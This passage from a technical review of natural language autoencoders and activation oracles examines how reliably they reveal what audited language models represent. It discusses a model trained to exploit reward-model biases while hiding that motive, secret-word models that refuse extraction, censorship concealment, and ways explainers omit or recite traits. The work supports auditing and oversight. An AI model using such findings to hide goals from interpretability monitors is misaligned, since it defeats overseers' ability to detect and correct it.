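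| Interwoven | Every text contains a comparison with Carthage | Mostly disappears, but more slowly |
| Contradictory | "France" and "Germany" change places everywhere | May last, because the wrong name still identifies the text |
| Conditional | Only texts about cooking mention Carthage | May last, because the marker helps identify cooking |

Exchanging two names has two advantages over asking a teacher for falsehoods. A simple search-and-replace on the finished texts leaves every other word the same. The team can also count how often the explainer writes "Germany" for a text about France, so it doesn't need a model to judge plausibility. If the team does need a judge, it should first test the judge on cases with known answers. Denamganaï planted a signal in the evidence to confirm that the judges were reading it, and could then attribute the judges' low scores to the descriptions.

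The conditional form matters most for auditing because a teacher's real biases are probably selective. For example, Claude might mention deception only in a certain kind of chat, whereas both Carthage markers were meant to appear in every text.

A marker that never appears in the final sample may still occur at a low rate. If it is absent from $n$ independent descriptions, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about $3/n$. With 1,000 descriptions this is 0.3%, so an auditor who reads 10,000 could still see the marker up to 30 times. A larger sample lowers this limit for one trained NLA, but the team needs several seeds to test whether other runs of the same recipe would also remove the marker.

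The length of run needed depends on the kind of content planted. The constant and interwoven markers had almost disappeared within 200 steps, so a short run is enough to see whether they are disappearing. False content needs a full run, because plausibility kept changing slowly throughout training.

### Planting a belief about the target model

No published experiment seems to have planted a claim about what the target model believes or intends. The love of Carthage was a sentiment in the teacher's writing, and the false statements were mostly about the source text. Auditors often care more about claims such as "the model suspects a trap", which nobody can check by reading the text.

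The existing accuracy scores probably wouldn't reflect a change in such claims, because Zhang and Turner's judge skipped anything it couldn't verify, and Lek and colleagues exclude claims about hidden computation. An NLA could learn to attribute suspicion to its target model in thousands of descriptions without changing either score.

A conditional marker would also work. In every text it writes about cooking, the teacher could add that the model doubts the author's honesty, and it could write its other texts as usual. If the finished NLA still reported doubt when it described new recipes, the teacher would be the likely source, although the target model might really distrust recipes.

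Training a second NLA could answer this objection. The team would train it for the same target model, but with the doubt attached to texts about gardening. Both NLAs would then describe the same activations from new texts about recipes and gardening. If the first reported doubt mainly for the recipe texts and the second mainly for the gardening texts, and the pattern held across several seeds, the difference could not come from the target model, because both NLAs would be describing identical activations.

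## Looking for content the teacher did not supply

Planted content shows what an explainer can retain from its teacher. Evidence that the explainer also reads activations must come from reports of things the teacher could not have supplied. The most striking example comes from a model that researchers trained to hide a motive.

### A motive absent from the NLA's training data

Samuel Marks and colleagues built the model from Claude Haiku 3.5 for an earlier study. Its training texts included documents about an invented paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, on biases in reward models (models that score an assistant's answers during training). The paper lists 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and against advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

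Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for this biased model entirely on generic text. They then had it describe the activation at the token that opens the assistant's reply for nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe. The descriptions generally mentioned reward-model biases more often as training went on, with an unexplained spike around the midpoint. Some named the Oxford study, even on generic prompts.

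The teacher is an unlikely source, because the warm-start texts it summarized did not include the invented documents.

The researchers then gave the NLA to auditing agents, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the biased model and had to find the root cause of its odd behaviour. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. The NLA helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen, such as chocolate in a recipe, to the idea of reward-model bias, but it didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

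The agents' success doesn't show where the descriptions came from. An agent won if its report showed that the model had learned of its biases as a documented phenomenon, and the researchers had extended the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals. A description that named the Oxford study would therefore help an agent win whether the verbalizer had decoded the name from the activation or reproduced it from its own training.

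### Reading or reciting

The verbalizer started as a copy of the biased model, so it could have produced the name from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its initial weights held implicit knowledge of the invented documents, and they interpret the result as NLA training eliciting that knowledge. The activation might have contained only a hint, and the verbalizer might have filled in the rest.

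If an auditor only wants to know whether the model ever learned about the study, a recitation by its copy is good evidence, because the copy learned about it from the same documents. But the recitation doesn't show that the model represented the study when it suggested chocolate.

One result is evidence that the verbalizers were reading the activations rather than reciting the study. The researchers also trained NLAs on a layer two-thirds of the way through the biased model, and these verbalizers often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Earlier work with a different method had also failed to find features for reward-model bias at later layers. A verbalizer that recited the study regardless of its input should have mentioned reward models at both layers. However, the NLAs came from separate training runs, and activations from the later layer may be a weaker cue for recitation.

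Exchanging the models would be a better test. One would train verbalizers from both the biased model and ordinary Haiku 3.5, then apply each to activations from both models:

| Verbalizer starts from | Activations come from | Expected if it reads | Expected if it recites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model | Biased model | Mentions the study | Mentions the study |
| Biased model | Ordinary Haiku 3.5 | No mention | Mentions the study |
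| Ordinary Haiku 3.5 | Biased model | Mentions reward-model bias | No mention |
| Ordinary Haiku 3.5 | Ordinary Haiku 3.5 | No mention | No mention |

If the biased verbalizer named the Oxford study when describing ordinary Haiku 3.5, it would have to be reciting, because ordinary Haiku 3.5 never learned of the study. If the ordinary verbalizer described reward-model bias when given the biased model's activations, but not when given those of ordinary Haiku 3.5, that would be strong evidence that it was reading the bias from the activations. If it didn't describe the bias in either case, the result would be harder to interpret, because it might lack the words for a study it had never encountered.

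Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this kind of exchange on two older explainers. One was Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into the prompt of a model with no special training, and the other was an explainer trained on LatentQA. They invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and controlled which model learned about them. The table gives the accuracy averaged over six attributes:

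| Which model had learned about the invented people | Patchscopes | LatentQA explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target model | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Only the explainer | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Removing the knowledge from the target model did not lower the scores, so these explainers were probably reciting. The zeros come from an earlier version of the dataset that had more possible answers, so they partly reflect a harder task. The later version had at most ten answers per attribute, and a linear probe on the target model's activations also averaged only 0.25, so much of what the explainers recited may have been guesses from a short list of learned answers rather than facts about particular people.

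NLAs do better in a similar test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* took verbalizers trained for four ordinary models and applied them to copies of those models that had been trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". On identical text, the descriptions mentioned the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The verbalizers had never learned which copy hid which word, so the gap between these rates must have come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* subtracted the original model's activation from the copy's and had the verbalizer describe the result. This recovered most of the secret words, and the most informative positions came before the user's message.

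These NLAs could therefore read something that only the target had learned. But "moon" was already in their vocabulary, while the Oxford study would have been new to an ordinary verbalizer. An explainer that shares the target's knowledge also doesn't always recite it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that an oracle trained on a model with a given secret word recovered that word only 35% of the time, compared with 94% for an oracle trained on the original model.

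A case from an audit shows how difficult the distinction can be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a question about animal welfare in the format of a well-known experiment on deceptive behaviour. In that experiment, a fictional company called Jones Foods wants the model to dismiss concerns about animals. Neither the prompt nor Opus 4.6's harmless reply mentioned the company, but the explanations did, and they often included the date December 2024, the month the experiment was published.

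The explainer came from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. An early snapshot had also mentioned Jones Foods in its replies to such prompts, so the explainer could have recognized the format and supplied the name itself. The explanations are good evidence that Opus 4.6 had learned about the experiment, but weaker evidence that it represented Jones Foods during that reply.

### Replies in the wrong language

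In the language-switching case, the explanations led to a discovery that researchers could check outside the model. In a sample prompt from Anthropic, a user writes in English, in the middle of the night, that their mother is sleeping in the next room while they sit drinking vodka. An early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian.

The explanation at the word "next" already included the phrase "the text opens with Russian", and the explanation at "sitting" described broken English "likely translated from Russian". Both words come before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

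A teacher model that reads awkward English may well guess that the text was translated, so the warm start could have taught the explainer to mention broken English. It is harder to see how the teacher could have supplied the right language. In each of five transcripts where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the explanations named the language of the reply long before the reply began and almost never named other foreign languages. A stock phrase learned from the teacher would not have changed to match the transcript.

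Shared knowledge is again a more serious alternative explanation. The explainer's snapshot may have trained on the same faulty data as the target model. If so, it could have recovered the English words from the activation and then made the same wrong guess about the user.

Evidence from a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, makes this less likely. It breaks an activation down into a fixed list of features and writes no text, so it does not generate guesses about who the user is. In the vodka transcript, a feature associated with "Russia" and "Moscow" became active at the word "next", so the activation there did carry something related to Russia.

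The explanations led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated responses, and they later found such examples. This supports their account of the cause but doesn't verify each explanation. All five transcripts also ended in a language switch, so a useful comparison would be similar English prompts that the model answered in English. If the explanations named Russian just as often for those prompts, a representation of Russian would not be enough to explain the switch.

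The claim "The text opens with Russian" is also false of the prompt, which is entirely in English. A judge that checks claims against the source text would count it as a confabulation, although it was one of the most useful claims in the investigation.

### Facts that Qwen3-8B could not report

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but can't or won't state. They used blog posts by writers from three age groups, prose from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by native speakers of nine languages. They removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer.

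Qwen3-8B then tried to name the age group, period or native language, using either the text itself or NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions in the text. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate with the descriptions.

The comparison gives the descriptions an advantage unrelated to hidden knowledge. The researchers sampled eight descriptions at each position, so Qwen received 32 to 64 per document and could go with the majority.

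The teacher may have contributed too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the warm-start texts after reading the documents, and it can probably recognize 18th-century prose or a Korean speaker's English better than Qwen. Claude Opus 4.8, another strong model, was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text. If Sonnet mentioned historical periods or non-native English in some of its texts, the verbalizer learned to associate those labels with the corresponding activations.

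The verbalizer receives only the activation, so Sonnet could not have supplied the answer for a new document. The result is therefore evidence that Qwen's activations contain information about the author and the period. It is weaker evidence that Qwen has recognized the period, because the verbalizer may have learned from Sonnet to make an inference that Qwen does not make.

The verbalizer's scores were far lower at the end of the warm start than 100 steps into reconstruction training. If the verbalizer had only passed on Sonnet's reading of texts, it should have scored highest right after it finished imitating Sonnet. Reconstruction training used neither Sonnet nor the correct labels, so Sonnet's reading alone can't explain the improvement.

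But reconstruction training mostly reinforces descriptions that the verbalizer already writes sometimes. Sonnet may have supplied a phrase such as "Victorian novel", which reconstruction training then taught the verbalizer to use for the right activations. An experiment could remove the stronger teacher by having Qwen3-8B write the warm-start texts. If the resulting NLA scored about as well, a stronger model than Qwen would not be needed to supply the categories.

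### Which reports improve with training

Bazzani and Mossing tracked their evaluations over 12 runs, using three random seeds for each of four training recipes. On average, every evaluation improved dramatically in the first 100 steps, but after that the evaluations diverged. The last column of the table below shows a judgement about whether someone who saw only the text could have given the answer.

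| What the description should reveal | After the first 100 steps | Could a teacher infer it from the text? |
|---|---|---|
| The secret word of a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | Kept improving for most of training | Rarely |
| A concept injected into the activations | Kept improving for most of training | No |
| The historical period of a book | Declined | Often |
| A method for solving a math problem | Declined | Often |
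| The age of a blog's author | Flat | Sometimes |
| Whether a misleading hint changed the answer | Flat | Rarely |

The injected concepts provide the clearest evidence in these runs that the explainer reads the activations. The researchers added a vector for one of 58 concepts to the target model's activations while it processed an unrelated document. Nothing in the document suggested the concept, so neither a teacher's summary nor a good guess at the text could have supplied it.

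Six evaluations are too few to establish that longer training strengthens what the explainer reads from the activation and weakens what the teacher inferred, although the table is consistent with this. A simpler explanation is that an injected concept changes the activation considerably, so naming it improves the reconstruction, whereas a book's period may matter much less.

The scores may also be flat because, as Bazzani and Mossing suggest, the activations may hold little information about the author's age or about what Qwen would have answered without the hint. Even Opus 4.8 was much worse at inferring age from the text than at inferring the other two attributes. Training can't help an explainer report information that the activation doesn't contain.

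Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that all five evaluations improved for three Claude models, though some only slightly. The Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86% on a classification test, so it had nearly all of its final score before reconstruction training had done much. A language model given the full text would do well on all five evaluations, so a high score could come from text inversion, though the evaluations can still show which checkpoint describes the text better.

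An NLA can reveal more about an activation and still make as many false statements as before, or more. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the Claude NLAs, and in the Qwen2.5-7B control of *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

Writing quality also declined steadily in the Claude NLAs, possibly in part because the researchers applied a logarithm to the verbalizer's reward. In informal tests without the logarithm, training converged more slowly, but the descriptions were much better written and more coherent at the same FVE.

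### Oracles from four checkpoints

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether reconstruction training teaches a general skill at reading activations. They took four training checkpoints of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer and used the same LatentQA questions to turn each into an activation oracle.

All four oracles did better than an oracle trained on the questions alone. The verbalizer had evidently learned something useful about activations by imitating a teacher's summaries, even though the teacher had no access to activations. Reconstruction training did not reliably add to this, since oracles from later checkpoints were not consistently better than those from earlier ones, and the oracle built from the warm-started verbalizer sometimes did best.

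Reconstruction training may mainly change which content a verbalizer mentions, whereas an oracle's question already determines what it should report. The extra fine-tuning might also have overwritten some of what the verbalizer had learned. The differences may partly be noise, since simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. A team that wants an oracle should try the warm-started checkpoint first, because it needs much less training than a full NLA.

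### Rewarding true claims

Neither imitation nor reconstruction directly rewards a verbalizer for being right. Bazzani and Mossing added such a reward at the end of training. They took three NLAs that had finished 500 steps of reconstruction training and continued for 50 more. At each step, Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four short continuations of it and a group of descriptions. It gave each description a score $s$ from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and the software added

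$$0.0213 \cdot \frac{s - 5}{4}$$

to the reconstruction reward. A description with the top score gained 0.0213 and one with the lowest score lost as much. The researchers chose this size so that the judge would account for about half of the variation in reward.

The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text. The only clear loss was that they revealed injected concepts less often.

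In an earlier attempt, the researchers penalized false claims throughout training, which also reduced them, but mainly by making the descriptions vague. For example, one source text announced an event where students of Korean could win Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA's description wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. With supervision throughout training, the description mentioned an "academic event or presentation" in a "likely university setting", which is correct but much less informative. The short version of the supervision largely avoided this problem. Its vagueness score was 3.6, compared with 3.2 before the supervision began.

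Like the teacher, the judge adds its own assumptions. It is given the text but not the activation, so it rewards statements that a good reader of the text would accept. It is instructed to ignore claims it can't check, including those about the model's inner state. But descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, so a sentence about the model's suspicions takes up space that a checkable true claim could have used to earn a reward. The judge would also penalize the claim "the text opens with Russian".

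The loss of sensitivity to injected concepts may be an early sign of this problem, because those concepts are in the activation and not in the text. The measured gain in accuracy is also open to question, since Opus 4.8 both supplied the reward and judged the claims afterwards. A different judge, or people, should check a sample. An auditor could also keep the checkpoint from before the supervision and run both versions on important transcripts. If only the earlier version reports a suspicion or a plan, the supervision may have removed a confabulation, or it may have trained the verbalizer to omit something real.

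## Omissions and default answers learned from supervision

When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded claims that a judge could check, their NLAs became worse at revealing injected concepts. Ordinary supervised training can also teach an explainer to leave things out, or to give a stock answer when it can read nothing useful. An auditor who doesn't know about these learned behaviors may mistake them for facts about the target model.

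### Oracles that missed the secret they were trained on

Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each hold one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative copies gave hints without saying the word, while strict copies refused attempts to extract it. The researchers then trained oracles with the same recipe and examples, varying only whether the training activations came from ordinary Qwen3-8B or one of the secret-keeping copies.

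The oracle trained on the leaf model was unusually bad at finding the word "leaf", although this training might be expected to make it especially good at reading that model. The table shows how often the oracles named the exact word for cooperative models trained only on the secret-word task, averaged over the five words.

| Request to the target model | Oracle trained on ordinary Qwen3-8B | Oracle trained on another secret | Oracle trained on the same secret |
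|---|---|---|---|
| Give a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Think about the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Reveal the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Give a hint, with a fixed neutral reply | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Something unrelated | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bersia and Gaintseva present the first row's figures as averages over all kinds of request, but their detailed results show that the figures apply to hints.

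In the fourth row, the researchers replaced the model's reply with a phrase such as "I understand", which contained no clue to the word. Guessing from recovered hints may account for part of the 35% in the first row. With the neutral reply, even oracles trained on another secret almost always failed. They may have learned to ignore something that all the secret-keeping models share, as well as one particular word.

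As a control, all three oracles received the same activations from a model trained on both "leaf" and "moon", so any differences in their answers must come from the oracles. On hint requests, the leaf-trained oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.011, compared with 0.060 from the oracle trained on ordinary Qwen3-8B and 0.069 from the moon-trained oracle. The moon-trained oracle gave "moon" a probability of 0.143, compared with 0.320 from the oracle trained on the ordinary model and 0.239 from the leaf-trained oracle.

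The effect was much smaller for strict models. On hint requests, the three kinds of oracle found the word 44%, 39% and 37% of the time, so accuracy had less room to fall. All the results come from five words and one base model.

### Where the word gets lost

The oracle might fail because it never extracts the word from the activation, or because it extracts the word but leaves it out of its answer. To test which happens, Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the oracles' internal states. Near the last layer, the probes identified which of the five words the target model was hiding about 93% of the time on hint requests for every oracle, compared with 20% for guessing.

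They then applied the oracle's output layer to the same states to see which words it favoured. For the cooperative leaf model, the median rank of "leaf" out of about 152,000 tokens was 3 in the ordinary oracle, 15 in the wave-trained oracle and 8,788 in the leaf-trained one. The leaf-trained oracle's states still distinguished the leaf model from the others, but the output layer no longer ranked "leaf" near the top.

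The probes may have learned to recognize each target model rather than its word, because they were trained and tested on activations from the same few models.

Bersia and Gaintseva found stronger evidence by removing the oracle's trained changes from six layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the correct word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. That could happen only if information about the word had reached those layers, so at least part of the failure comes from how the oracle uses that information afterwards. Removing the changes from the first six layers reduced the probability to almost zero.

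This experiment used only 20 samples per word and tested each oracle only on its own secret. The removal might raise the probability of other words just as much. It also only partly repaired the leaf-trained oracle, raising its probability for "leaf" from 0.14 to about 0.29, while the ordinary oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.63 on hint requests.

The oracle's confidence was not a reliable warning. In one comparison on the leaf model, the leaf-trained oracle gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86 and "leaf" only 0.28.

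### A possible cause

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues independently found the same blind spot in oracles for small models with a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines, and for secret-word versions of Gemma-2-9B. They offer a simplified explanation, which they call speculative. Suppose the activation for a text $x$ is roughly

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x) + q(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the ordinary model's average activation, $\delta(x)$ reflects the particular text, and $q(x)$ comes from the trait, such as the love of Italian food. The training questions are about the text, so the correct answers depend on $\delta(x)$. If every training activation contains some $q(x)$ and no correct answer mentions it, talking about it always raises the loss. The oracle learns to ignore it. An oracle trained on the ordinary model never encounters $q(x)$ in training, so it has no reason to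 learn this.

Fornasiere and colleagues built their oracles from the models that had the trait, so the oracles may instead have inherited their failure to report it. Bersia and Gaintseva's results count against this explanation, because their oracles all started from ordinary Qwen3-8B.

Mixing an equal amount of ordinary chat into the secret-word data used to train the target models reduced the problem when the reply contained hints. The same-secret oracles then found the word 66% of the time, compared with 73% for other-secret oracles and 78% for the ordinary one. With the fixed neutral reply, the figures were 15%, 33% and 84%. Dilution therefore helped most when the reply contained hints. It is also not an option for an auditor who can't choose how someone else trained the target model.

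The most practical remedy is to train the oracle on a checkpoint from before the trait appeared. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that this works only if the trait came from an identifiable training step. A trait that emerged in pretraining may have no earlier checkpoint without it, and they have not tested traits that develop gradually.

An NLA could have a similar weakness. Its reconstructor can learn to add whatever all activations have in common, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning it. But the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on the biased Claude Haiku 3.5 did describe reward-model bias, so training an NLA on the audited model doesn't always make it omit that model's traits.

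### Default numbers and the default "No"

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the tests of public Qwen3 oracles discussed earlier, the target model had to solve arithmetic problems without writing out its reasoning. The correct answers to four of them were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. When the researchers asked whether the model was about to produce a number, the oracle replied "the number 10" every time. When they asked what the model was planning to answer, it replied 12 twice and 123456789 once. The oracle gave the same few numbers even for 1 + 1. The researchers caution that the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, because they did not check those.

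Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of their content. On a test about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUC was 0.83.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures whether the scores put the cases in the right order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In this invented example, the oracle always answers "No":

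| Reply | Sycophantic? | Probability of "Yes" | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.40 | No |
| B | Yes | 0.20 | No |
| C | No | 0.30 | No |
| D | No | 0.10 | No |

Two of the four answers are right, so the accuracy is 0.50. There are four ways to pair a sycophantic reply with an ordinary one, and the sycophantic reply has the higher probability in three of them (A and C, A and D, B and D), so the AUC is 0.75. The probabilities contain information that the written answers omit, but an auditor still needs labelled examples to set the threshold.

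Bauer and colleagues attribute the near-chance sycophancy results in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* largely to the default "No". But those results were already AUCs, at most 0.60, and the default can't explain them unless they were computed from the written answers. The test used only 20 prompts, so chance may partly explain the results.

### What the question contributes

An oracle that can't read an activation can still answer from the question alone, because it learned in training what answers to such questions look like. In one problem from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the target model was working out how many ice cubes remained in a frying pan. When asked what information the model was missing, the oracle named "the number of fish caught on the first day". When asked what alternatives the model was considering, it mentioned the number of eggs laid by two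 hens. Both answers suit the questions but are unrelated to the ice cube problem.

Other answers are too general to be wrong. The oracle often reported that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits most mathematics problems. In a sample of 77 probes from 33 reasoning transcripts, a judge model classified 49.4% of the responses as vague or generic. The question can also suggest a problem that doesn't exist. The oracle reported missing information 59% of the time even when the target model had everything it needed.

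An NLA's verbalizer also learns biases from the warm start, but it takes no question, so the auditor's wording can't introduce a suspicion into its explanation. An unprompted mention of deception is therefore better evidence than a "Yes" when an explainer is asked whether the model is being deceptive. But an auditor can't ask an NLA about a topic its explanation leaves out.

For oracles, even small changes of wording matter. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, found a much larger effect than the shifts of about 10% that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured. Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The model usually recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo then gave an oracle activations from 16 such replies, taken from the point where the recommendation began, and varied only the question:

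| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

Questions that list the options also have a default answer. On activations from unrelated texts, the oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases, so "walk" is an informative answer but "drive" is only weak evidence of what an activation contains.

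Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 replies that went on to recommend walking, but also for 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that the model initially leans towards walking and sometimes switches to driving. The oracle, itself a version of Qwen3-8B, may instead have recovered the question from the activations and made the same mistake. The baseline from unrelated texts can't rule this out.

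Published scores may also reflect favourable question wording. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each evaluation and reported the score for the one that did better on separate validation prompts. This is a reasonable way to measure what an oracle can do, but an auditor looking for an unknown trait has no validation answers for choosing between wordings.

### Checking a silence or a stock answer

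A linear probe on the same activations can show whether an explainer omits something. If the probe detects a property in new examples and the explainer doesn't report it, the activations contain usable information that the explainer misses. The new examples should come from different texts and, where possible, different models, so that the probe can't succeed by recognizing its training cases. In the sycophancy test above, a probe reached an AUC of 0.77, but the researchers evaluated it on its own training data, so the comparison with the oracle unfairly favors the probe.

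Scoring the possible answers often recovers information that the written answer hides. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this on models hiding one of 20 secret words. At least 98% of the oracles' wrong written answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote things like "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing at all, and often copied a word from the question. The researchers then measured the probability of each candidate and took the highest:

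| Oracle | Correct when it writes an answer | Correct when scoring 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Random guessing among the candidates would be right 5% of the time. The method needs a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't have. The oracle's stated confidence can't replace the method, because the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" for practically every answer.

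Without a list, an auditor can sample several answers and keep those that agree. Bauer and colleagues raised precision on a secret-word task from 46.6% to 94.3% by requiring at least eight of ten samples to match. The filter kept only 19.4% of the cases and discarded about three-fifths of the correct answers. Agreement also can't expose a default answer, because the samples from an oracle that always answers "10" all match.

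Auditors should therefore choose several phrasings in advance, report the results for all of them, and run each on unrelated activations to measure its default answer. If a question offers two options, they should ask it in both orders. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this and averages the difference between the two options' scores. If the true difference is $s$ and the order shifts it by $b$, the two versions give $s + b$ and $s - b$, which average to $s$. Averaging does not remove a general preference for one of the words, so auditors still need the baseline from unrelated activations to correct for it.

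An explainer's failure to mention a concept is uninformative unless it has named that concept elsewhere under the same conditions. Jo argues that each wording needs its own positive control, a case where the answer is known to be present. Results also depend on the layer and the number of activations. Torrielli and colleagues found that their Qwen3.6-27B oracle named the secret word 6% of the time when given activations from halfway through the model, and 41% of the time when given activations from three-quarters of the way through. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to backtrack. The oracle's average score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received the last 50 activations instead of only the last one.

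A positive control from ordinary text may miss the kind of blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva found. An oracle trained on the leaf model might report leaves when given activations from a passage about a garden and still fail to report the model's secret, because it learned to ignore only what was present throughout its training. If the explainer was trained on the model under audit, a second explainer trained on an earlier checkpoint or a related model is a better check for what the first one omits.

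## Controls that change what the explainer is given

A positive control shows that an explainer can report something, but not where a particular report came from. An auditor can investigate that by changing the explainer's input and checking whether the report changes. The table lists such controls, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

| Control | Extra work | Result that points away from the activation |
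|---|---|---|
| Remove the activation, or use one from another text | One more answer | The claim stays |
| Sample again | About ten more answers | The claim appears in only a few samples |
| Give an ordinary model the text | One answer from another model | The ordinary model makes the same claim |
| Keep the tokens but change the text before them | New texts and new runs of the target model | The claim stays although the target's situation has changed |
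| Shuffle the labels | A second warm start | Correct labels give no lower loss than shuffled ones |
| Vary the warm start | Several complete explainers | Only explainers with one teacher or proxy task make the claim |

### Removing or replacing the activation

Qwen3 models know about subjects that the Chinese government censors, but they often lie about them or refuse to discuss them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* includes a case study of this behaviour. The researchers gave Qwen3 models prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps in Xinjiang, then asked the public oracles what the models were hiding. The oracles produced relevant facts, but they did so more readily when they received no activations at all, so the facts alone do not show that the oracles had read concealed knowledge from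 the activations.

This happens because the explainer and target share knowledge. An oracle for Qwen3 is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it encodes the same facts, and a question that names the topic is enough to elicit them. The researchers suggest that training the oracle on questions about hidden information also weakened its censorship. Three topics are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a true answer that sounds secret is not evidence that the activation contained that information.

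An oracle may behave strangely without an activation, because it always had one during training. A vector of zeros doesn't solve this, since the oracles' injection formula divides by the activation's length. An activation from an unrelated text is a better replacement. It resembles the activations the explainer was trained on but carries the wrong information. This replacement also works for NLAs, which have no question to answer.

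Denamganaï builds this replacement into the score. In the task described earlier, telling a true account of a conversation from slightly altered ones, the true account may look more plausible even to a judge with no useful evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeats the test with explanations shuffled among conversations. If $s$ is the score with the right explanation, $f$ the score with shuffled ones and 1 a perfect score, then

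$$\text{gain} = \frac{s - f}{1 - f}$$

A score of 0.70 sounds respectable, but if shuffled explanations give 0.60, the gain is only 25%.

Judges need the same check. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used a separate judge for each family of models with an implanted quirk, and measured false alarms by having each judge look for its quirk in descriptions of models from other families. If a judge finds a love of Italian food in the description of a model without that trait, some of its other detections are probably false too.

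These replacements can't catch every effect of shared knowledge, because the activation itself can lead the explainer to draw on its own knowledge. Li and colleagues showed this with two more versions of their invented people. In one, people's attributes fitted their names, so a name hinted at the person's country. In the other, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. They trained a target model on each version but trained the explainer only on LatentQA.

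The explainer named the right country 72% of the time for the first target and 3% for the second. For the second target, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. It apparently recovered the name from the activation and guessed the attributes from the name. Replacing the activation with an unrelated one would have removed the name and changed the answer, so the explainer would have passed the replacement test even though its answers reflected its own assumptions.

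As a remedy, Li and colleagues suggest using questions that the explainer and the target answer differently when they read the same input. If the explainer switches to the target's answer after receiving the target's activation, it has probably read that answer from the activation.

### Sampling the same activation again

Resampling removes claims that the explainer makes only occasionally. When an oracle can't identify a secret word, its guesses tend to vary between samples. Bauer and colleagues used a filter that requires eight of ten samples to agree, which discards many of these guesses.

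A habit learned in the warm start affects every sample, so it can pass a filter that keeps only claims repeated across samples. Suppose the filter requires a claim to appear in at least eight of ten samples, and the explainer calls any refusal "evasive" with a probability of 0.95, whatever the activation contains. That claim has a 98.8% chance of passing. A claim that the explainer makes half the time has only a 5.5% chance, even if it is the one that depends on the activation.

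In a related test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared explanations of neighbouring activations. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often claims in the final token's explanation also appeared in the explanations of earlier tokens. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. Comparing positions uses more evidence than resampling one activation, but a stock phrase will recur across positions too. They checked only claims about the text, so the result may not hold for claims about what the model believes.

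### Giving an ordinary model the text

If an ordinary language model makes the same claim after reading the transcript, the transcript is enough to explain the claim. The explainer might still have read it from the activation, but the auditor has learned only what a careful reader of the transcript could have said.

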